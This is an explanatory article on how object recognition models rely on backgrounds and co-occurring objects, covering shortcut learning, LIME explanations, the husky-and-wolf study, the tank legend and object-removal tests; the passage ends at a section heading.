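# How much object recognition models rely on backgrounds and co-occurring objects

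## What context is and why a classifier learns to use it

Object recognition is the computer vision task of naming the things in a photograph. Today's programs are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled pictures. In the simplest case, a label such as "cow" applies to the whole picture and does not mark which pixels are the cow. A network trained on such pictures can therefore learn from the fields, fences and barns as well as from the cows. An object's context is everything else in the image. A model's context reliance is how much its answers change when the context changes and the object does not.

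Recognition models come in several kinds. An image classifier takes a photograph and gives each label on a fixed list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Its answer is the most probable label. This approach suits pictures with a single subject. A multi-label classifier scores each label separately, so it can report a person, a dog and a frisbee in the same picture, or none of them. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score.

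Most classifiers in this field learned from ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts when Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its annual competition used 1,000 categories and one label per photograph. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program had to put a box around the object as well as name it, to test whether the program had learned what the object looks like "rather than its image context".

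The other standard collection, COCO (Common Objects in Context), was built on nearly the opposite view. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) argued that many objects, such as sunglasses, cellphones and chairs, are too small or too ambiguous to identify without their surroundings. They wanted cluttered everyday scenes, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone mostly returns large dogs in the middle of the frame. The collection has 328,000 images with 2.5 million individually outlined objects in 91 categories, 80 of which were included in the 2014 release. An average image contains 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of the images show a single category, compared with more than 60% in the part of ImageNet they examined.

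The foreground of an image is the pixels of the object that the label names, and the background is all the other pixels. A farmer standing next to a cow is therefore background when the label is "cow". If farmers appear in many cow photographs, the farmer is also a co-occurring object, meaning an object that often appears in the same images as another. Co-occurring objects can mislead a classifier just as scenery can. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a classifier labels a bird feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird". In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), a ski mask in front of the Alps leads a model to answer "ski" although the picture contains no skis. Context also includes layout. *Contextual Relabelling of Detected Objects* (2019) counts the relative positions and sizes of objects as context, along with which objects appear together.

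### Why training for accuracy rewards context

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its average error on the training photographs. A useful cue can lower that error wherever it lies in the picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) write in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve by using "any generalizing correlation between images and their labels". *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) similarly says that recent models will learn a shortcut as long as it helps reduce the error.

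The usual example of a classifier relying on context is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, and then fails on cows at the beach. A real study often cited alongside it, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), used pictures of wild animals from twenty camera traps and found that classifiers did poorly at locations not seen in training.

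Some invented numbers show why the cheat pays. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 95% of cow photographs show grass while 5% of camel photographs do. Suppose also that, within each species, the look of the animal has nothing to do with what it is standing on. The two kinds of evidence then simply multiply:

odds of cow to camel = prior odds × evidence from the animal × evidence from the background

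The prior odds are 1 to 1, and grass favours cow by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. If an animal on grass is so blurred that its shape favours camel by only 4 to 1, the combined odds are 19 / 4 = 4.75 to 1 for cow, a probability of about 83%, and the classifier outputs "cow". In a clear photograph, the shape might favour camel by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 100 to 19 for camel, a probability of about 84%, and the classifier outputs "camel". The grass still lowers the probability of camel, which would have been 99% without it.

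Suppose the shape of a blurred animal points to the right species four times out of five. A classifier that uses only the animal gets 80% of blurred photographs right. A classifier that combines shape and background always follows the background, because odds of 19 to 1 outweigh odds of 4 to 1, and it gets 95% right. Training for average accuracy therefore favours the combined classifier, even though it gets every blurred camel on grass wrong and the animal-only classifier would get four in five of them right. Blurred camels on grass make up just 2.5% of the blurred photographs, so they have little effect on the average.

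This arithmetic is correct as long as the 95% and the 5% hold. They do not hold at a zoo that keeps its camels on a lawn, but the classifier will still treat grass as 19 to 1 evidence for a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, so calling a correlation spurious is partly a judgement about where the model will be used. Whether using context is a fault depends largely on that judgement.

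An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem. Researchers usually shuffle one collection of photographs and split it into training and test sets, so both have the same share of cows on grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position.

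### Why the background gets used even when the object is clear

When the camel is blurred, a classifier has a good statistical reason to use the grass. But networks also use backgrounds in the many photographs where the animal is sharp and its shape is enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They analysed linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs, on tasks where the object alone always determines the label and the background merely correlates with it. They found two mechanisms that lead these classifiers to use the background anyway.

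One reason involves the size of the weights. Given enough time, the usual training method settles on the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Fitting more photographs takes larger weights, probably because a bigger collection contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape has to fit every photograph that way. If it also gives some weight to grass, the background helps it classify the majority (cows on grass, camels on sand), and it needs the animal's shape mainly for the exceptions, which are few and so require only small weights. Training arrives at this mixed solution because its weights are smaller overall. As exceptions become rare, the weight on the background approaches 1 in the units of the theorem. Swapping the background then subtracts about 2 from a margin of about 1, which is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

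Their other mechanism arises from how the weights change over the course of training, and it works even where the first is absent. In the first steps, every photograph changes the weights by about the same amount. The background weight therefore grows in proportion to the share of photographs that follow the correlation minus the share that break it, which in the cow and camel example is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Later steps reduce the background's part in the score only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, because the classifier already fits most photographs and they now change the weights very little. To check that this happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every image appeared twice, once with an added cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered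 the others ten to one. Networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, even though the duplicates added no new information.

Backgrounds also have the advantage of being big. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. Some use of a correlated cue is statistically optimal, as in the blurred camel, so they calculated what an optimal classifier would do and looked for reliance beyond that. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours were both correlated with the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was the worse predictor. They found the same with Waterbirds, a set of composite images that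 show land and water birds against land or water scenery. The bird matched the label 99% of the time throughout. As they strengthened the link between background and label, accuracy on birds in the wrong scenery fell much further than it would have for the optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, restored some of that accuracy. A real network may well therefore give grass more weight than the optimal 19 to 1.

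The most complete mathematical result so far is also the most pessimistic, but it concerns a very small network. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts the label on its own. A third input matches the label most of the time. They proved that the network learns to use the third input first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the correlation and to zero on those that break it. The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, such as 5% of camels on grass, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule, although it does not forget the shortcut.

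### Information available, used and needed

These results make it likely that classifiers rely on context, but they don't show how much a particular model does. Tests of that reliance often conflate three questions: whether the background carries information about the label, whether the model uses that information, and whether the model needs it to be right. The answers can differ for a single photograph. In a sharp photograph of a cow on grass, the grass carries information, and a classifier that uses it will be a little more confident, but it would have answered "cow" anyway. The classifier would need the grass to answer correctly if the cow were blurred and its outline looked more like a camel's.

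To test whether photographs contain information about an object's class outside the object itself, researchers can remove the object from every image, train a new classifier on what remains, and see whether it beats guessing. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs whose objects and backgrounds they had separated, and got around 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, gave a different result. When the almonds in one part of the data were covered in uniform blue, a newly trained network did no better than guessing. Removing an object can still leave clues about it, however. Xiao and colleagues found that a model trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on background images, which they attributed to the size of the hole where the object had been.

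Finding out whether a model uses the background requires keeping the object fixed, changing the background and seeing whether the model's predictions change. When Xiao and colleagues moved objects from backgrounds of their own class to backgrounds of random classes, models trained on ImageNet lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. Testing whether backgrounds contain information about the class is not a substitute, because models differ in how much of that information they use. On identical background-only images, a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) scored 43.6% when trained on the nine classes and 17.8% when trained on all of ImageNet. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) treats above-chance accuracy on background regions as a measure of contextual reliance. That interpretation is too strong when the classifier learned from those regions alone.

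A model needs the background of a photograph if it classifies the photograph correctly but would get it wrong without the background. Xiao and colleagues estimated that their models needed the background for about 35% of images, counting those that a model classified correctly as a whole but got wrong with the object on a random background. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a random background can point to a wrong class. The model might have classified some of those images correctly with the object on plain grey.

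*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) shows that a classifier can use information it hardly needs. Its plant disease classifier scored 98.97% on whole photographs, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone, where guessing among the 15 classes gives 6.7%. The model therefore responds to something outside the leaf, or to the leaf's outline, which the masking did not fully remove. Yet removing the background lowers accuracy by only a little over two points. The paper calculates a coefficient of 0.762 (1 − 23.58/98.97) and interprets it as the share of the model's predictive ability that comes from the leaf. But accuracy does not divide into a leaf share and a background share. Leaves alone preserve 97.6% of the full accuracy and backgrounds alone 23.8%, which add up to about 121% because leaf and background partly carry the same information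 and some of the background score comes from chance.

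## Inspecting one classifier's explanations: the husky and the tank

The simplest way to look for context reliance is to examine which parts of a photograph produced a single prediction. Many methods show this with a heat map, a copy of the photograph that highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. One well-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

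### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME explains one label at a time, for example why a classifier gave a photograph a high probability of "wolf".

1. It divides the photograph into patches of adjoining, similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. It hides a random subset of the patches by painting them grey. A list of ones and zeros, *z′*, records which patches are still visible in the altered picture *z*.
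3. It runs the classifier on the altered picture and records the probability of "wolf", *f*(*z*). It repeats this for many random subsets.
4. It gives each altered picture a weight, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the altered picture and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. Pictures close to the original count most.
5. It fits a linear model, *g*(*z′*) = *w* · *z′*, which predicts the probability by adding up one number for each visible patch. The fit makes the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² as small as possible while using no more than a chosen number of patches.

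Suppose a picture has two patches, an animal and the snow around it. In this invented example, the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 with both visible, 0.75 with only the snow, 0.15 with only the animal and 0 with both hidden. Weights of 0.75 for the snow and 0.15 for the animal reproduce all four numbers, so LIME would highlight the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Inception, an image network from Google. For one photograph, its top three labels were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but LIME highlighted the fretboard as the reason for "electric guitar", so the network's mistake was still based on the guitar itself. Explaining each Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

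### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations like these help people notice the problem. They hand-picked 20 training photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and those inputs came from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

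The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

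| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, even for a small group. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Twelve students had already spotted the snow on their first look, and some of the others might have spotted it on a second look without the explanations.

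Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they trained the bad classifier "intentionally", but people often retell the experiment as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a 2017 example in which Evgeniy Nikolaychuk describes a neural network that was meant to learn dogs and wolves but learned grass and snow instead. Ribeiro and colleagues chose photographs in which snow perfectly separated the two animals, so the experiment cannot show how often a classifier picks up snow from an ordinary collection. It does show that most of these students recognised a glaring fault when they were given a correct explanation of it. The evidence that the classifier used snow is also limited, because it comes mainly from the classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs, which varied the animal as well as the scene.

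### The network that learned the weather

The tank story is older than the husky experiment and is supported by much less evidence. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including those the researchers held back from training, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. Someone then notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

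Branwen collected versions of the story from several decades and found that almost every detail varies, including what the network had learned:

| Teller | What the network was meant to separate | What it had learned instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny days (tanks) and cloudy days (no tanks) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy days (tanks) and sunny days (no tanks) |
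| Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Two rolls of film, one developed darker |
| Blay Whitby, 2012 | An army range with and without tanks | Morning and afternoon shadows |
| Tomaso Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Sunny days (American) and cloudy days (Russian) |

The 1992 article is one of the earliest versions in print, though a BBC documentary had told a similar story in November 1991. Two people have since recalled hearing it earlier, one in a course in 1990 and the other in 1984, in a version with pigeons instead of a network. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI research, also told the story in a 1992 book. Jeff Kaufman, who looked for the source in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the book repeats the article's version nearly word for word but doesn't call it a "legend", as the article does. Neither the article nor the book gives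 a source for the story.

Engineers did work on recognising tanks in the 1960s. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that he and his colleagues at Philco-Ford had built a layered network for finding tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63. He said it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Branwen found no mention of a failure in Kanal's recollections or in the 1964 paper by Kanal and N. C. Randall. Branwen also doubts that their system could have learned overall brightness. A related 1962 report describes a filter, the Laplacian, that removes a picture's absolute brightness before recognition begins.

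The story most likely began with a comment from an audience member. In a 2013 e-mail, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say in the e-mail that anyone checked. Branwen suggests that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system and that people retelling the story over the years turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. That is a reasonable guess, but Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project.

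The CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a declassified contractor's report, describes a project similar to Kanal's, in which a machine learned to separate tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. On images outside its training set, it correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, for an overall accuracy of 84.3%. If the overall figure weights each image equally, about five in six of the test images were tanks, and a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The engineers thought "over-training" might have caused some of the errors, and they listed context (the imagery around the target) among the variables they still had to check. Their conclusions don't mention weather or lighting, and the "tanks" in their list of targets could be storage tanks.

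Other engineers of the period wanted their machines to use context. A design in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) would have identified an airfield from the combination of aircraft, a runway and a group of buildings.

Nobody has produced a report, photographs or a named researcher for the failure itself. Kaufman adds that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened. Such a failure may still have happened in a classified project, but the story is not evidence that it did.

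A better example is a real case that Branwen quotes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher. Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the alcohol formed different bubbles on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, another kind of heat map, showed that it used the bubbles, not the insects.

Branwen thinks a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness, partly because researchers often brighten and darken training photographs at random. That seems right, but these changes do little to reduce reliance on backgrounds, since a darkened photograph of a cow on grass still shows grass.

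### Why one heat map is weak evidence

If the tank story had happened, LIME might well have failed to reveal that the classifier relied on brightness. LIME can only attribute a prediction to the presence or absence of patches, and the brightness of a whole photograph isn't confined to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". Branwen still expects a heat map to expose a brightness detector, because the highlighted pixels would be scattered across the image and not on the tank.

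The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in training data so that they knew which models relied on them. They then tested three types of explanation, including feature attribution, which produces heat maps. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also indicate that a model depended on a cue when it did not. Snow behind a wolf is close to the easiest case for such a test, and Dietterich's bubbles were at least visible once the heat map pointed to them.

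Heat maps are also somewhat noisy. LIME hides patches at random, so two runs on the same photograph can rank the patches differently. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images, with the same patches every time, had an average agreement of 0.889 on the ranking of the ten most important patches, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. That is fairly stable, but dividing the photograph into different patches could change the map further. Researchers have proposed several steadier versions of LIME, including S-LIME and GLIME (both cited in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026).

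A perfectly repeatable map can still misdescribe the classifier if LIME's linear model fits the classifier badly. Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.95 when the animal, the snow or both are visible, and 0 when neither is. If all four pictures count equally, the best-fitting weights are about 0.63 for the animal and 0.63 for the snow. The map therefore highlights the snow strongly, although hiding it would not change the probability as long as the animal stayed visible. The two weights also predict an impossible probability of 1.27 for the full photograph, which shows that the fit is poor. Because readers need to know how good the fit is, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures it separately for every image and takes it into account when interpreting LIME's maps.

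Even a well-fitting map applies only to pictures similar to the one it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for one photograph but not for the model as a whole, or the reverse. For text, they wrote a procedure that uses the words that matter across many documents to select a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect. They had no equivalent for images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. People who inspect an image classifier by eye therefore have to choose the photographs themselves, and can easily pick the striking ones.

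Heat maps also measure the wrong quantity for judging how much a model relies on the background. LIME's weights describe changes in a probability, but accuracy changes only when the most probable label does. Suppose there are two labels, and hiding the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" by 0.10 in each of two photographs, so the snow has the same weight in both heat maps. The answer changes to "husky" in the photograph where the probability was 0.55 but remains "wolf" in the one where it was 0.95. To find out how often the answer depends on the snow, a tester has to hide or replace it in many photographs and count the answers that change.

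## Testing with the object removed

A tester can hide the wolf in every photograph, leave the snow visible, and count how often the model still predicts "wolf". Some researchers test a model already trained on unedited photographs, while others train a new one on the edited photographs. The two methods give widely different scores, so a background-only accuracy means little unless the reader knows which kind of photograph the model was trained on.

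Removing an object from an image requires choosing a region to cut out and something to fill it with. The easiest region is a bounding box, the rectangle that annotators drew around the object, but cutting it out also removes the background in its corners. A mask, which marks the object's pixels, follows the outline and keeps that background. The fill can be a plain colour, pieces copied from the rest of the background, or inpainting, in which a program generates plausible content. All of these can leave clues to what the object was. A box preserves the object's size, a mask also preserves its shape, and an inpainting model may put back whatever usually appears there.

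### Networks that never see the object

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out every labelled object box in the ImageNet competition's photographs and trained AlexNet, an influential early network, on the 289,031 training photographs that were still at least half background. On 50,000 test photographs, this background network picked the right one of 1,000 classes 14.41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Another AlexNet, trained and tested on objects cropped to their boxes, scored 60.82%, slightly better than the 58.19% of an ordinary AlexNet on whole photographs. This doesn't prove that backgrounds do harm, because cropping also locates the object for the network and enlarges it.

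Zhu and colleagues also tested people. Because 1,000 classes are too many for a person to keep in mind, the researchers merged them into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew these classes then looked at 256 images, taking about two minutes over each.

| | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 41.65% | 18.36% |
| Object only | 75.32% | 81.25% |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that networks exploit background hints much better than people do, but the comparison favours the network. It had been trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out photographs and could also learn from them what the size of a black box implies about the class. The paper mentions no such training for the volunteers. With so few images, the network's six-point deficit on objects is much less certain than its 23-point lead on backgrounds.

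Adding the background network's scores to the object network's in a weighted sum raised accuracy only from 60.82% to 61.75%. Backgrounds were informative on their own, but they contributed less than one percentage point when the object was also available. A better way of combining the two networks might have gained more.

### What the hole gives away

For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues made three background-only versions of each photograph. The first covers the object with a black box, and the second blacks out only the object's exact shape. The third fills the box with repeated copies of the largest strip of background outside it. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version, and others on whole photographs, objects cut out against black, and objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. The table gives each network's accuracy; guessing would get 11%.

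| Trained on | Black box | Tiled box | Black outline | Whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 54.3 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 42.1 |
| Tiled box | 38.5 | 50.3 | 40.8 | 49.1 |
| Black outline | 36.8 | 42.5 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| Whole photographs | 32.9 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 86.0 |
| Objects on black | 23.6 | 22.6 | 27.9 | 54.6 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 15.3 | 14.6 | 26.7 | 73.2 |

The networks that learned from backgrounds scored between 42% and 49% on whole photographs, so they had learned something that helps identify the classes. The network that scored 70.9% fell to 42.5% on tiled boxes, which don't show the object's outline, so much of its success probably came from the shape of the hole rather than the background.

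The last two rows show the check for leakage. Neither network had useful backgrounds to learn from, so both should have scored about 11% on pictures without objects. When a box replaced the object, the network trained on objects on black scored 23%, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to the size of the box, and the other scored about 15%. Size may not explain all of the excess, because some training objects probably kept a rim of their old background. An algorithm cut out the objects, and Xiao and colleagues removed bad cut-outs by hand only from the test set. Tiling was meant to disguise the box, but it reduced the leakage by only about one percentage point.

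A black outline reveals more about the removed object than a black box does. The network trained on random backgrounds had an accuracy of 15.3% with the box and 26.7% with the outline. The outline also leaves more background visible, but this network's training gave it no reason to associate backgrounds with classes, so the extra accuracy most likely came from the object's shape.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, wrote this kind of leak as a formula. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the picture after filling. *I*(*x′*; *C*) is the information that the filled picture carries about the class, and a vertical bar means "once this is known":

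*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x′*)

A tester wants to measure the first term on the right, the information in the visible pixels. *I*(*M*; *C*) is the information that the hole's shape and position give about the class. The term after the minus sign is the information the mask would add once the filled picture is known. If the hole is plain black, the picture already shows the mask, so this term is zero and all of *I*(*M*; *C*) counts towards the score. If the fill hides the hole well, the two mask terms roughly cancel.

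Masks alone can leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Their masks marked the pixels that explanation methods had ranked as important, so the result is weak evidence of how much object outlines leak.

A plain fill also causes errors in the other direction, because large black shapes are rare in the normal photographs a network learns from. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on a larger set of whole photographs, then tested it with the same boxes filled with either black or tiles. It scored 34.0% with black and 43.6% with tiles, although the visible background was identical.

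In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found both kinds of error with a ResNet-50. They compared black and grey fills with their own method, layer masking, which computes each layer of the network from the visible region and pads the edge of the hole with averages of neighbouring values. To isolate the effect of shape, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which hides as many pixels but destroys the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, switching from the broken mask to the intact one lowered accuracy much less with black or grey fills than with layer masking. The hole still looked like the object, partly because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey, and a tester would mistake the remaining accuracy for reliance on the background. The network also often called a blacked-out prairie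 grouse a black grouse, which would make the background seem less useful than it was.

### Inpainting can put the object back

A good inpainting model leaves no obvious hole, but it has also learned from photographs which things appear together, so it may put the removed object back. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting for this reason. A model trained on many photographs of insects on flowers may fill a gap in a flower with an insect, and the "background" would then still contain the class they had removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise a similar concern that a model may regenerate a dog's snout because a snout is the most likely thing to be there.

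*Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that inpainting models can invent unrelated objects in the hole, fill it with something that matches its outline, or rebuild the object they were supposed to remove. *CLIPAway* (2024) describes the return of removed objects as a common issue with diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by training their model to give consistent results when the mask grows or becomes a rectangle. A tester can use part of this idea by widening the mask before filling it, though this also removes some of the background.

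Even a clean fill leaves traces outside the mask, such as the object's shadow. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) checked for these traces in a test of 30 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers inpainted every labelled example of an object in 100 COCO photographs, then ran an object detector, which still found the erased object in 20 of them. Dropping those 20 lowered the models' average context-reliance score from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed their ranking. The true number of photographs with traces could be higher than 20, because the detector can miss faint ones, or lower, because it may itself rely on the scene and report an object that is absent.

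As a control, the same researchers inpainted patches of plain background as large as the object. This shifted the log-odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41 in the two models they tried, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object. Inpainting itself therefore had a comparatively small effect in that test.

### The jaguar-shaped hole

*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of fill can matter. Conservationists count jaguars by recognising individuals in photographs from their rosettes, which form a different pattern on every coat. The study tested whether recognition models match the coats or the surroundings, using photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal. A model takes each of 371 test photographs in turn and ranks the others by similarity. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if the other photographs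 of the same jaguar always come first.

One study scored each model on cut-out jaguars and on backgrounds, then divided the background score by the jaguar score. One set of backgrounds had a black jaguar-shaped hole. In the other, an inpainting model filled the hole, prompted to generate jungle vegetation and no animals. The study also extended the hole to the jaguar's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it, which obscures the outline.

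| Across 102 models | Jaguar-shaped hole | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.501 | 0.396 |
| Models with a ratio of 1 or more | 12 | 3 |

With the hole, nine more models appeared to recognise jaguars at least as well from the scenery as from the coat. MiewID-MSv2, a model trained on wildlife, fell from 0.85 with the hole to 0.52 with inpainting. Black-and-white outlines without any scenery averaged 0.366 on the same scale, so the silhouette is informative by itself. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues suggest that the hole reveals pose, cropping and framing. But the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.964), so either set would probably do if the aim is only to compare models.

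The ratio is hard to interpret because it rises both when a model does better on backgrounds and when it does worse on jaguar coats. One version of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, scored 0.228 on inpainted backgrounds and 0.277 on jaguars, a ratio of 0.82. ConvNeXtV2-Base, another general-purpose model, scored 0.209 on both. Its ratio of 1.00 makes it appear more reliant on backgrounds than DINOv3, even though it extracted less from them.

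I-JEPA, which had the highest inpainted ratio, scored 0.278 on backgrounds alone, 0.238 on cut-out jaguars and 0.238 on whole photographs. It identified the animal better from the background than from the jaguar itself, yet adding the background to the jaguar left its average score unchanged. The model may still have used the background, with gains in some photographs offsetting losses in others.

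### Ordinary models and the limits of the test

Models trained on whole photographs do much worse at classifying backgrounds than networks trained on backgrounds. On photographs with the object blacked out, the ordinary AlexNet scored 3.83%, while the background network scored 14.41%. Five ordinary ImageNet models scored between 12% and 21% on the tiled version of ImageNet-9, where chance is about 11%.

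Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered objects with a white patch and tested 32 ordinary networks on 1,000 classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.89% for ResNet-18 to 5.88% for a very large network, and it generally rose with a network's accuracy on normal photographs. They took this to mean that better networks use the background more. The patches sometimes left objects of the class visible, such as some of the ants in a picture of ants. They assumed that such mistakes affect all networks alike, but a better network is probably also better at spotting a leftover ant. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested six models, some of them newer, on inpainted backgrounds and measured an average accuracy of 13.3%.

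None of these scores measures how much a model uses the background when the object is visible. If a network trained on backgrounds can identify the missing objects, that shows only that backgrounds carry information about them. When an ordinary model is tested on backgrounds, its answers may only reflect how it reacts to unfamiliar input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this argument about language models.

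In language research, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples where this was possible and edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences still used the first, overriding the strong cue from the second. An image classifier could likewise learn from photographs whose backgrounds strongly suggest the label and still rely on the object.

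A model's score on images with the object removed doesn't necessarily show how much the background affects its answers when the object is visible. A program that guesses from the scenery only when it can't find an object would score well on such images, yet changing the scenery behind a visible object would never alter its answer. A model could also score poorly without the object but still be swayed by the background when the object is visible, and Xiao and colleagues report something close to this. EfficientNet-b0 scored 11.9% on tiled backgrounds, about the same as guessing, while ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. But when the objects were visible and only the backgrounds changed class, EfficientNet-b0 lost 11.9 percentage points and ResNet-50 lost only 6.0.

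## Testing with the object on a different background

Testers cut an object out of its photograph and paste it onto another background to make a composite. The object is the same in both pictures, so a change in the model's answer must come from the new background or from the cutting and pasting. The main difficulty is telling these two causes apart.

### How ImageNet-9 recombines objects and backgrounds

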